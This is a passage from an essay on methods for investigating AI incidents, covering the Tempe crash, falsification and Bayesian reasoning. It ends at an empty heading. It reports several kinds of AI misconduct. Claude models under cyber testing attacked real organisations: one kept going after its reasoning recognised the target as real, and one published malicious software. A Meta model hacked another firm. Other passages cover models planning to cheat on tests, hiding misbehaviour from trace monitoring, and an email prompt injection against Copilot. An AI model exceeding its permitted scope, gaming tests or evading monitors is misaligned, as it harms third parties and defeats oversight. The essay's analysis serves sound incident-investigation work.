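In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed having language models read incident reports and infer possible causes, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as fault-tree analysis. The proposal began as a short course project. It is attractive because a model could process a whole database, but the model can only suggest causes from what is in the reports. From a news story about the Tempe crash, it could suggest that the operator was distracted, but it couldn't rule out her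 claim about the tablet unless the reporter had seen the tablet's log.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from how developers built the system and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a web page containing malicious instructions, are specific to the situation. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe something, understand it, choose a good action or carry that action out. The term doesn't imply that an AI system has a human-like mind.

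The framework is meant for AI agents, mostly ones based on language models, so it needs some adapting to fit a car. In Tempe, observation worked reasonably well, because the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The main cognitive error was in understanding, as the software kept misclassifying her and mispredicting her path. The system factors behind this error were that the software discarded her earlier positions and didn't allow for jaywalking. Contextual factors include her crossing away from a crosswalk and the absence of Volvo's emergency braking.

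On this analysis, the main cause was bad prediction, and the lesson is useful to engineers building similar software. Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, the framework has no obvious place for Uber's decision to put only one person in the car, even though it draws on aviation methods that cover organisational causes.

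*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) traces the Tempe crash to the organisation and culture around the technology as well as to the technology itself. Much of the NTSB's analysis does the same. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager working only on the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to log unusual events, it moved from two operators per car to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and use the tablet.

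Uber also knew that operators broke the rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18, fired nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. If so, replacing her with another lone operator would have done little good. The lesson is to monitor operators, restore the second operator and make somebody responsible for safety.

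*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) combines two established methods for a similar purpose, the Swiss Cheese Model and a checklist of management failures. In the Swiss Cheese Model, an accident happens when gaps in several layers of protection line up.

Some causes only appear when an investigator considers the technology and the organisation together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that analysts can't understand failures in complex systems by examining each component separately, because some problems come from how the components interact. The Tempe crash is a good example. Uber's engineers designed the software to rely on the operator in an emergency, while its managers gave her more to do and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. The software waited one second, as designed,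 which gave the operator time to respond, but she didn't know there was an emergency.

The three accounts are compatible, and an investigator with enough evidence should give all of them. The organisational account probably matters most for legal rules and safety frameworks, since it explains why several safeguards were missing at once. But it is the easiest to abuse, because an investigator can blame a poor "safety culture" for almost any accident. It is convincing here because it rests on specific facts that others could check, such as the rarely watched videos.

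### Hindsight, accident models and root causes

Knowing that an accident happened makes it look more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. The people who were told an ending judged it more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

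Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. The evidence supports a weaker but still serious criticism than that the crash was predictable. Uber had good reason to expect that a distracted operator would sooner or later fail to notice a pedestrian, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, operators regularly encountered them, and managers knew that some operators used their phones. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and nobody had recorded a pedestrian injury or death on that stretch of road in ten years. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the Uber car.

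To limit hindsight bias, investigators should write down what each person knew on the date of each decision and judge the decision on that alone. Explaining how the same facts could have led to a trip without a crash also helps, since considering other outcomes tends to reduce the bias. Ideally, investigators would also check how often operators looked at their phones on trips without a crash, because looking only at crashes is selection on the outcome. Uber's records don't allow this. The company recorded a video check only when it revealed a violation, so nobody knows whether the 18 operators with recorded violations came from 20 checks or 2,000.

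A method can bias an investigation too. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and argued that "what you look for is what you find". Every manual is based on some model of how accidents happen, and investigators who follow it find the kinds of causes that the model includes. They then tend to fix only those. The study examined manuals, not investigators at work, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice, but the three analyses of Tempe suggest that it is real.

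The obvious remedy is to use a second method with different assumptions and to list the facts that did not fit the first. Database annotators face a similar problem. Pittaras and McGregor suggest that annotators look up similar past incidents when a report lacks technical detail. For the Facebook mistranslation of "good morning", this means looking at other translation failures before suggesting causes such as limited training data. This is sensible when there is little other evidence, but annotators could repeat one wrong label in later incidents. They could reduce this risk by writing down their own view before looking at the earlier labels.

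The search for a "root cause" has drawn more basic criticism. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) argues that the name encourages hospital investigators to look for a single cause, and that hospitals often respond with weak measures and fail to check whether they work. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on loss of control over AI by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, goes further, claiming that disasters never have a single root cause.

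Two accounts of the Tempe crash began with different causes. On 7 November 2019, the public broadcaster KPBS (2019) opened its story with the software's failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian. On 19 November, the NTSB gave the "probable cause" as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Someone who read only the start of one account would blame either the software or the operator, depending on which account they read. Although the NTSB's probable cause was the operator's failure, it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber.

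It is better to list each contributing factor and who could change it, and then check whether the changes worked. For example, Uber removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so its report isn't much evidence that the change would work at the old speed.

### Which records an investigator of an AI agent needs

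The NTSB could answer most of these questions because Uber's car recorded a great deal and Uber handed the data over. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files or leaks their emails may also leave detailed records, but several parties hold them, and some delete them quickly. This table is based mainly on the requirements that Ezell and colleagues set out:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who is likely to hold it |
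|---|---|---|
| User prompts, system prompts, web pages and other inputs, with times | What the agent had to work with, including any malicious instructions | Developer or deployer |
| Outputs and actions, including those of filters and connecting software | What the agent did, and which component failed | Developer or deployer |
| Reasoning traces (text the model produces while working on a task) | Whether it overlooked or misinterpreted something | Usually the developer |
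| Exact model version and settings | Whether investigators can reproduce the failure | Developer or deployer |
| Training documentation and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the problem | Developer |
| Permissions, account settings and installed software | What the agent was able to do | User, sometimes the deployer |
| State of each tool before and after, with error messages | Whether a tool failed or the agent misused it | Whoever provides or runs the tool |

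Sidhu and colleagues say an organisational analysis also needs records of who approved a design change, which safeguards the company had documented and how staff could escalate a concern. Outsiders rarely see these records. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, attributes many of them to poor organisational decisions, but reports that internal processes are underrepresented because companies and governments disclose so little. For most incidents, outsiders can therefore attempt the technical analysis but can only guess at the organisational one.

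An investigator should ask everyone involved to preserve their records before starting the analysis, because records are often deleted soon after they are made. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigating or the setting is riskier, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems sensible, though it means storing more private data about people who will never be involved in an incident.

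Reasoning traces can be very informative. OpenAI's models, for example, have described a plan to cheat on a test in their traces before carrying it out. But a trace doesn't always reflect the process that led to an action, and training a model not to produce incriminating traces can teach it to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it. An investigator should therefore check a trace against the logged actions, as the NTSB checked the operator's account against the tablet.

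EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to explain a failure without these records. An attacker could extract confidential data from Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed to catch the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a genuine user request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

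These explanations call for different fixes, and an investigator might be able to tell which is right from the model's reasoning traces and full logs. To judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, the investigator would also need documentation of the defences before and after it. Developers sometimes give outsiders this kind of access, as in the independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, an outside investigator can only label both explanations "potential" and name the records needed to decide between them.

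## When one incident refutes a general claim

Once an investigator has established what happened in an incident, somebody may argue that it proves a safety framework or a risk classification wrong. The argument usually runs like this:

1. If the framework is right, a certain general claim is true.
2. An incident happened that could not have happened if the claim were true.
3. So the claim is false, and the framework is wrong wherever it depends on that claim.

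For example, AI companies test how well their models can hack, often with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full capabilities. This is only sensible if the model can't reach anybody else's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models got onto the internet during such tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. If Anthropic's testing relied on the claim that a model under test never reaches an outside system, these incidents show that the claim was false.

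The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise, and there is often good reason to. The framework may not imply such a strong claim, the incident report may be wrong, or the failure may be due to something other than the claim.

### One black swan

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this kind of argument. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, because the claim amounts to "there is no swan that isn't white". But no number of white swans can prove the claim, because the next swan might be black.

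Popper counted a theory as falsified only when scientists had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, so one odd observation was not enough. Few AI incidents meet that standard, because the company has usually changed the model or the software around it by the time outsiders hear of the failure. Good logs can partly make up for this, since they let other people check the original event instead of repeating it.

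Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses Popper's idea of falsification to answer the common objection that one cannot generalise from a single case. His best example is Galileo's challenge to Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo imagined two equal weights falling side by side, then stuck together. The joined object weighs twice as much as either weight, so on Aristotle's view it should fall faster than they did separately, which is hard to believe. Aristotle's view survived for another half century, until the air pump let people drop a feather and a piece of metal in a vacuum and watch them fall at the same speed. That one test was convincing because the two materials are so different that if weight makes no difference to how fast they fall, it is unlikely to make a difference for any other objects.

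Flyvbjerg also argues that detailed case studies are good at finding "black swans", or counterexamples, because a case that seems to fit a general claim often turns out to contradict it when studied closely. While studying urban planning in the Danish city of Aalborg, he found business leaders making secret deals with politicians to block competition. He concluded that this had "effectively falsified" the economists' model of free markets. This example is much weaker than Galileo's, since few economists claim that businesses never collude.

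Danish Didactics' *Grundrisse*, a blog post about Flyvbjerg's article, points out a contradiction in it. Flyvbjerg argues that predictive theories can't be found in the study of human affairs, but then a case study would have nothing to falsify. The post concludes that he is wrong about the theories, since several of his own examples test one. This is less of a problem for AI incidents. Nobody has a general theory of AI accidents, but companies make many specific claims that could turn out to be false, such as that a test environment has no internet connection.

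### Crucial cases

Some cases test a claim much better than others. The political scientist Harry Eckstein called the best ones crucial cases, and *Case Studies* (Levy, 2008) describes two kinds. In a "most likely" case, the claim should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there is very damaging. A claim gains strong support when it holds in a "least likely" case, where conditions are least favorable to it. Levy calls reasoning from this second kind of case the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere".

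Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. It picked one workplace that followed all the safety regulations instead of sampling many. This was a most likely case for the claim that the regulations protect workers. If the clinic found brain damage there, less careful workplaces probably had the same problem.

The opposite results are weak evidence. Suppose an AI agent leaks customer data at a start-up with hardly any safeguards. This is little evidence against the claim that good safeguards prevent leaks, because nobody expected the start-up to prevent one. The same leak at a company with elaborate safeguards would be much stronger evidence. Levy's own example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. One would most expect a government to act like a single rational decision-maker in a crisis, so it was informative that much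 of the evidence didn't fit that model. The same finding in a study of routine budgeting would not have been surprising.

Levy adds that crucial cases work only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher specifies in advance what evidence would count against it. This is a problem for AI incidents, because nobody chooses them in advance. After a failure, people can easily decide that the safeguards had been especially likely to work, even if nobody thought so beforehand.

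Even a researcher who plans ahead can misjudge a case. Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if planning gave way to political power in Aalborg, it would probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local business lobby was unusually strong too. Hertog calls the traditional grounds for such choices "relatively hazy", and Rohlfing discusses an argument by Beach and Pedersen that most likely and least likely cases make no sense in research that traces causal mechanisms. The idea of most likely and least likely cases still seems useful for AI incidents, as long as the judgment is based on something written before the incident, such as a developer's published report explaining why it expected a safeguard to hold.

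### What a framework actually claims

Much of a safety framework consists of rules, which can't be true or false, so an incident can only refute the assumptions behind them. For example, OpenAI has a rule that a model at the "High" level needs extra safeguards before release. An incident could refute the assumption that those safeguards are enough, or that a model below High can't do much damage in a cyberattack.

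A framework may not state the assumptions behind its rules, so the analyst has to write them down and can easily make them stronger than anyone intended. For example, a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, not that it will never cause an accident. A fair approach is to find the weakest assumption under which the rule still makes sense, then check whether the incident contradicts it.

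Anthropic writes that testing models without their usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A fair reading allows for some containment failures and requires only a weaker claim, such as that failures are rare and that Anthropic notices them quickly. But the earliest of the three incidents dates from April 2026, and Anthropic found it only in late July, when OpenAI's Hugging Face incident prompted it to review its records. So the case refutes at least the part of this claim about noticing failures quickly.

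A single incident doesn't refute the part about failures being rare. In *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, a reply to Flyvbjerg in *Forum: Qualitative Social Research*, Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018) agree that a single case can refute a claim, but only if the claim is about every case. For example, a non-smoker with lung cancer doesn't refute the claim that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to develop it. At most, they say, such cases weaken the claim. By the same standard, they say that a significance test that "rejects" a hypothesis hasn't falsified it, because improbable results sometimes happen and the hypothesis may have been very plausible to begin with.

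Citing Dion, Levy allows that a small number of cases can refute even a claim that one thing "nearly always" follows another. This makes sense for cases picked at random. If a safeguard works 99% of the time, the chance that it fails in all of three random trials is one in a million. But incidents are not a random sample, since they come to light because something went wrong. A safeguard that works 99% of the time will still fail about 100 times in 10,000 trials, so three reported failures are compatible with the claim that it nearly always works.

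Anthropic found its three incidents, which involved six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs. BTW Media warns against turning those six runs into a failure rate of about one in 23,500, because the runs reviewed differed in model, test, configuration and date. The incidents prove that such breaches can happen, but they neither refute nor establish a claim about how often they happen.

### How much one report should change a belief

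The second premise is that the incident happened as reported, and reports can be wrong before an investigator makes any mistakes. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models "broke out" of an isolated test environment. By Anthropic's account, the internet connection was open by mistake and the models never deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version. Someone who read only Fortune might conclude that the incidents refute the claim "Claude doesn't try to escape from tests", but Anthropic's account doesn't support that conclusion.

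Reports of a similar incident at Meta disagree about the harm. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says the incident caused no damage. A second OECD record, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), describes changes to the other company's internal systems and counts them as harm to property. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* also reports the changes and attributes them to one unnamed person. The claim "no model under test has damaged an outside company's systems" is therefore false according to the second OECD record but consistent with the first.

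As reports are never certain, it is often more useful to ask how far a report should lower one's confidence in a claim than whether it refutes it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of such a report if the claim is true ÷ chance of such a report if the claim is false)*

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident, or has odds of 9 to 1, that a safeguard stops every attack of a certain kind. Then a newspaper reports that an attack got through. The analyst thinks there was a 50% chance of such a report if the claim is false and a 5% chance if it is true, since reporters sometimes misunderstand what they are told. The report is therefore ten times more likely if the claim is false, so the analyst divides the odds by ten. If an independent investigation of equal weight then confirms the report, the analyst divides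 by ten again and is left about 8% confident in the claim. An engineer who accepts the same evidence but started out 99% confident would still be about 50% confident.

| | Analyst's odds | Analyst's confidence | Engineer's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| After the newspaper report | 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| After the independent confirmation | 0.09 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

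One fairly good report leaves the analyst undecided about the claim, and a second makes it look very doubtful. The engineer can reasonably keep believing the claim for longer, but enough such reports should change the engineer's mind too. Popper's black swan is the extreme case, in which the observation is certain and would be impossible if the claim were true, so the claim's odds drop to zero at once.

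The second step requires independent confirmation. If a second newspaper repeats the first one's story, it would probably have done so whether or not the story was true, and the analyst should stay at about 0.47. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed one of the hacking incidents of 2026, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a report that the same testing company, Irregular, was involved in incidents at all four. Several disclosures that trace back to one tester's mistake are only slightly stronger evidence than a single disclosure against the claim that outside testers reliably seal off their test environments.

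### Blaming something else

Even when the framework does imply the claim and the report is accurate, a third way to resist the argument is to reject a background assumption instead of the claim. A claim predicts very little without such assumptions, which philosophers call "auxiliary". In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions at once, including assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In Anthropic's tests, the auxiliary assumptions included that the environment was sealed, the instructions to the model were accurate and the logs were complete.

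Blaming an auxiliary assumption is often right. According to a well-known story, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that fossil rabbits in Precambrian rock would refute the theory of evolution. Scientific American calls the story apocryphal and asks whether such a find would refute the theory. A sensible geologist would first check whether somebody had misdated the rock.

When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and attributed the deviation to an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviation the same way and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both explanations were reasonable when astronomers first proposed them, and the difference only became clear when they looked for the planets.

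Popper held that scientists should accept a rescuing assumption only if they can test it independently of the failure it explains. Uneasy Money's *Dr. Popper* (2019), a post on an economics blog, objects that a strict reading of this rule would have forced astronomers to abandon Newton's theory over Uranus's orbit, although an unseen planet did turn out to explain it. This is a good reason not to give up a claim too quickly, but it doesn't remove the need to look for a test. Imre Lakatos's version of the rule avoids the problem by judging a series of rescues over time. He considers a research programme healthy if its rescues predict new facts that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest failure.

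Levy describes the same temptation in political science, where some researchers claim that democracies never go to war with one another. Most investigations of apparent exceptions conclude that one of the countries wasn't really a democracy or that the conflict wasn't really a war. Each conclusion may be correct, but if researchers adjust the definitions whenever a new case turns up, no war could count against the claim. Levy warns them to watch for this especially when they like the theory.

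### The misconfiguration defence

In 2026 the auxiliary assumption most often blamed was the one about the test set-up. Anthropic's three incidents all happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up around the models was more at fault than the models' behaviour.

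Whether this is a fair defence depends on which claim it is meant to protect.

Misconfiguration is no defence of the claim that Anthropic's test environments are sealed, because that claim rules out misconfigured environments. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made a related point in a letter about the Meta incident, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

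The incidents didn't test the claim that Claude doesn't try to break out of sealed environments, because the models used a connection that was already open. That is a good defence of this particular claim, but OpenAI couldn't use it for the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out.

The hardest claim to judge is that Claude doesn't attack systems that it recognises as real. Here the defence depends on what each model did after signs appeared that its target was real:

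- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
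- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise.

The misconfiguration explains how all three models reached the internet. It also makes their first attacks unsurprising, since Anthropic had told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Anthropic writes that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. If the logs are accurate, one run is enough to refute the claim that Claude never attacks systems that it recognises as real. Anthropic could make a narrower claim, for example that Claude never attacks real systems that it recognises as off limits, but that would need testing too.

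Bayes' rule shows why attacks made after the model recognises a system as real are stronger evidence than the first attacks. Again with invented numbers, suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a model avoids attacking real systems when it can tell that they are real. A well-behaved model misled by its developer might attack a real system in 30% of misconfigured tests, and a badly behaved one in 40%. Seeing an attack would then lower the analyst's confidence only to 87%. But suppose a well-behaved model would continue after recognising the system as real only 2% of the time, against 40% for a badly behaved one. Seeing the model continue would lower the analyst's confidence from 90% to 31%. Misconfiguration is therefore a good defence only for behaviour that would be unsurprising from a well-behaved model in a misconfigured test.

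The defence also depends on evidence about what the models took to be true, much of it from their reasoning traces. The Office of Representative Casar had asked Anthropic for evidence beyond the transcripts. In a follow-up letter, it objected that it had asked the company to rule out exactly this possibility, that a model "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". The worry is reasonable because traces aren't always reliable.

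Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that tests the defence, because nobody had misled the model about its internet connection. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. An accidental connection can't explain those actions. The misconfiguration may still have mattered in the other three incidents, but this case counts against the idea that fixing the connection would solve the problem.

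In September Anthropic published a new assessment and largely dropped the part of its defence that excused the models. It wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says the assessment contradicts the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gives the misconfiguration as the cause and says that no model decided to break out. The two articles are compatible, because the misconfiguration can explain how the models reached the internet without excusing what they did there. But a researcher who codes causes from short summaries could easily miss this. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, describes the incidents as a malfunction due to misconfigured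 test environments.

The September assessment also covers a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic didn't discover it until August. In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's later admission fits this doubt well, though it doesn't show that METR had identified the right reason why the audits failed. METR recorded its doubt before the relevant failures came to light, and that kind of evidence is usually missing after an incident.

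Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task, with no solution inside the permitted environment, to its pre-release tests. This is a real improvement because it tests the July defence, which would be wrong if models that could see the mistake kept attacking anyway.

Meta gave outsiders much less to test. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". The comparison doesn't help much, since Anthropic's models had behaved in three different ways. To judge Meta's defence, an outsider would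 need to know what Meta had told the model about its environment, whether the model noticed that its target was real, and what it did next. Meta's explanation may well be true, but for now it is only a reason to suspend judgment about the model, not evidence that the model behaved well.

If a company claims that its models are safe "when correctly configured" but never specifies what a correct configuration is, no incident can refute the claim, because the company can attribute any incident to a misconfiguration. To prevent this, the company can write down before a test which connections must be closed, what the model must be told about its limits, and who will check. If a model then attacks an outside system in an environment that passed those checks, the company can't blame the configuration without admitting that its checks were inadequate.

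A developer that honestly blames an incident on a misconfigured test defends a claim about its model by admitting a fault in its own work. One such fault is an accident, but repeated faults are good evidence that the developer can't set up tests reliably. A framework that relies on sealed tests then has a serious problem, however well the models behave.

The table below applies to cases whose facts are well established. For less certain reports, "refutes" means "lowers confidence in", by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule.

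| Type of claim | Example | What one established case does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | "Our models never attack systems that they recognise as real" | One attack of this kind refutes it. The developer can retreat to a narrower claim, which then needs a test of its own. |
| Existence | "A model can break into a real company during a test without anyone intending it" | One such break-in proves it. No number of uneventful tests would refute it. |
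| Sufficiency of a safeguard | "If our filters are on, they block this kind of attack" | An attack that succeeds while the filters are on and working as specified refutes it. If the filters were off, as in Anthropic's tests, the case leaves the claim untested. |
| Frequency | "Fewer than one test in 10,000 reaches an outside system" | One case doesn't refute it. It may lower confidence a little, and by more if there were few tests in which the failure could have happened. |

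## When a lesson from one incident applies to other systems

After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second wait before its software braked in an emergency. That change doesn't show that other companies' driverless cars should always act immediately when something goes wrong, because acting immediately can make an accident much worse. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet along the road.

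One solid counterexample can refute a general claim, but a lesson from one incident applies to another system only if there is reason to expect the same result there. "Act immediately" is a bad summary of the Tempe crash because it leaves out why the delay in braking was harmful. Braking earlier would have slowed the car before the collision, but driving off immediately after a collision has no such benefit.

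### Getting more out of one event

Organisations that seldom have accidents have little experience to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to deal with this. One is to learn more from each accident by looking at more aspects of it, interpreting it in several ways and asking what it reveals about the organisation's own priorities. For example, each of the three analyses of the Tempe crash found causes that the others missed.

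The other way is to simulate experience, using near misses and "hypothetical histories", which are accounts of how the event could have gone differently. The "or fewer" in the paper's title refers to accidents that never happened, which an organisation can still learn from.

Near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids another plane, the airline can conclude that its planes are in danger of colliding or that its pilots are good at preventing collisions. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. This is probably because people count an event as a success if nobody was hurt, even when that was only luck.

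March and colleagues also point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to interpret it correctly. These two needs can conflict. If everyone at a company agrees that an accident was a freak event, they can get back to work quickly, but they may have learned nothing.

Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research* explains how a single case can inform others by distinguishing between generalising to a population and generalising to a theory. The Tempe crash involved one test vehicle, which is too small a sample to support conclusions about test vehicles in general. But it supports the theory that people monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The theory also applies to quite different systems. For example, it predicts that a lawyer will stop checking a drafting tool's citations after months without a mistake. Yin compares a case study to an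 experiment, which scientists repeat under new conditions before they rely on the result. Studying lawyers would be a second test of the theory, which would need narrowing if they checked just as carefully after months of good results.

### Selection on the outcome

The main objection to learning from incidents is that they are all failures. Suppose a researcher collects 50 cases in which an AI system gave customers harmful advice, and finds that in 40 of them no human had reviewed the advice. This looks like a strong argument for human review. But suppose these 50 cases came from 1,000 deployments, of which 800 had no review:

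| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Human review | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

Most failures lacked review simply because most deployments did. If only 400 of the 1,000 deployments had lacked it, the failure rate would have been 10% without review and about 1.7% with it, and review would have looked very valuable. The researcher would have had the same 50 reports in either case. From these reports alone, the researcher can conclude only that review doesn't always prevent failure, since ten of the failed systems had it.

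Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), tested whether choosing cases by their outcome had affected the conclusions of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics. When she looked at cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed every time. For example, some scholars thought that repressing labour unions helped growth because the fast-growing economies of East Asia had done it, but she found little sign of this across developing countries in general. King, Keohane and Verba argue in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely used book on research methods, that a study can't show what caused an outcome if every case in it has that same outcome.

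Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), argue that even researchers who don't want to generalise should worry about selection bias. One danger they discuss is "complexification based on extreme cases". Anyone who studies a disaster closely enough will find odd details that are also present on plenty of uneventful days, and may be tempted to add each of them to the explanation.

Comparison groups can also mislead. Human review may reduce failures even though the table shows equal failure rates with and without it, because companies may use review mainly for their riskiest systems. If those systems would have failed 15% of the time without review, review prevented two thirds of their failures. To find out, the researcher would also need to know how companies decided which systems to review.

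### Tracing the cause within a case

Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) defends process tracing as a way to find causes. The researcher looks for evidence of each step between a suspected cause and the outcome. Good evidence for every step can show how the cause led to the outcome without a comparison group.

Suppose that in one of the 40 failures, a pharmacy's system drafted a message with ten times the correct dose, and the software sent it to a patient without anyone reviewing it. The patient took that dose and became ill. Three pharmacists later read the draft without being told it contained an error, and all three spotted the mistake. This is good evidence that the lack of review contributed to this patient's illness, whatever the failure rates are. But it doesn't show that adding review would reduce failures overall.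 Busy reviewers might catch wrong doses but approve other bad advice, or the pharmacy might test its software less carefully because it expects reviewers to find the errors.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two tests that are especially useful here. A "hoop test" checks for evidence that should be present if an explanation is right, so the explanation is doubtful if that evidence is missing. The Tempe operator's claim that she was using the tablet failed a hoop test because the tablet's log showed no input. A "smoking gun" test checks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong, such as a log entry recording why the software issued a command. An explanation can still be right without a smoking gun, since many causes leave no such record.

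King, Keohane and Verba value process tracing as a way to get more observations from one case, but doubt that it can usually support strong causal conclusions on its own. Their doubt is more reasonable for revolutions than for software, because historians can't inspect every step by which a famine led to an uprising, while a good log may record most of the steps between a sensor reading and a car's movement.

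### When one medical report is enough

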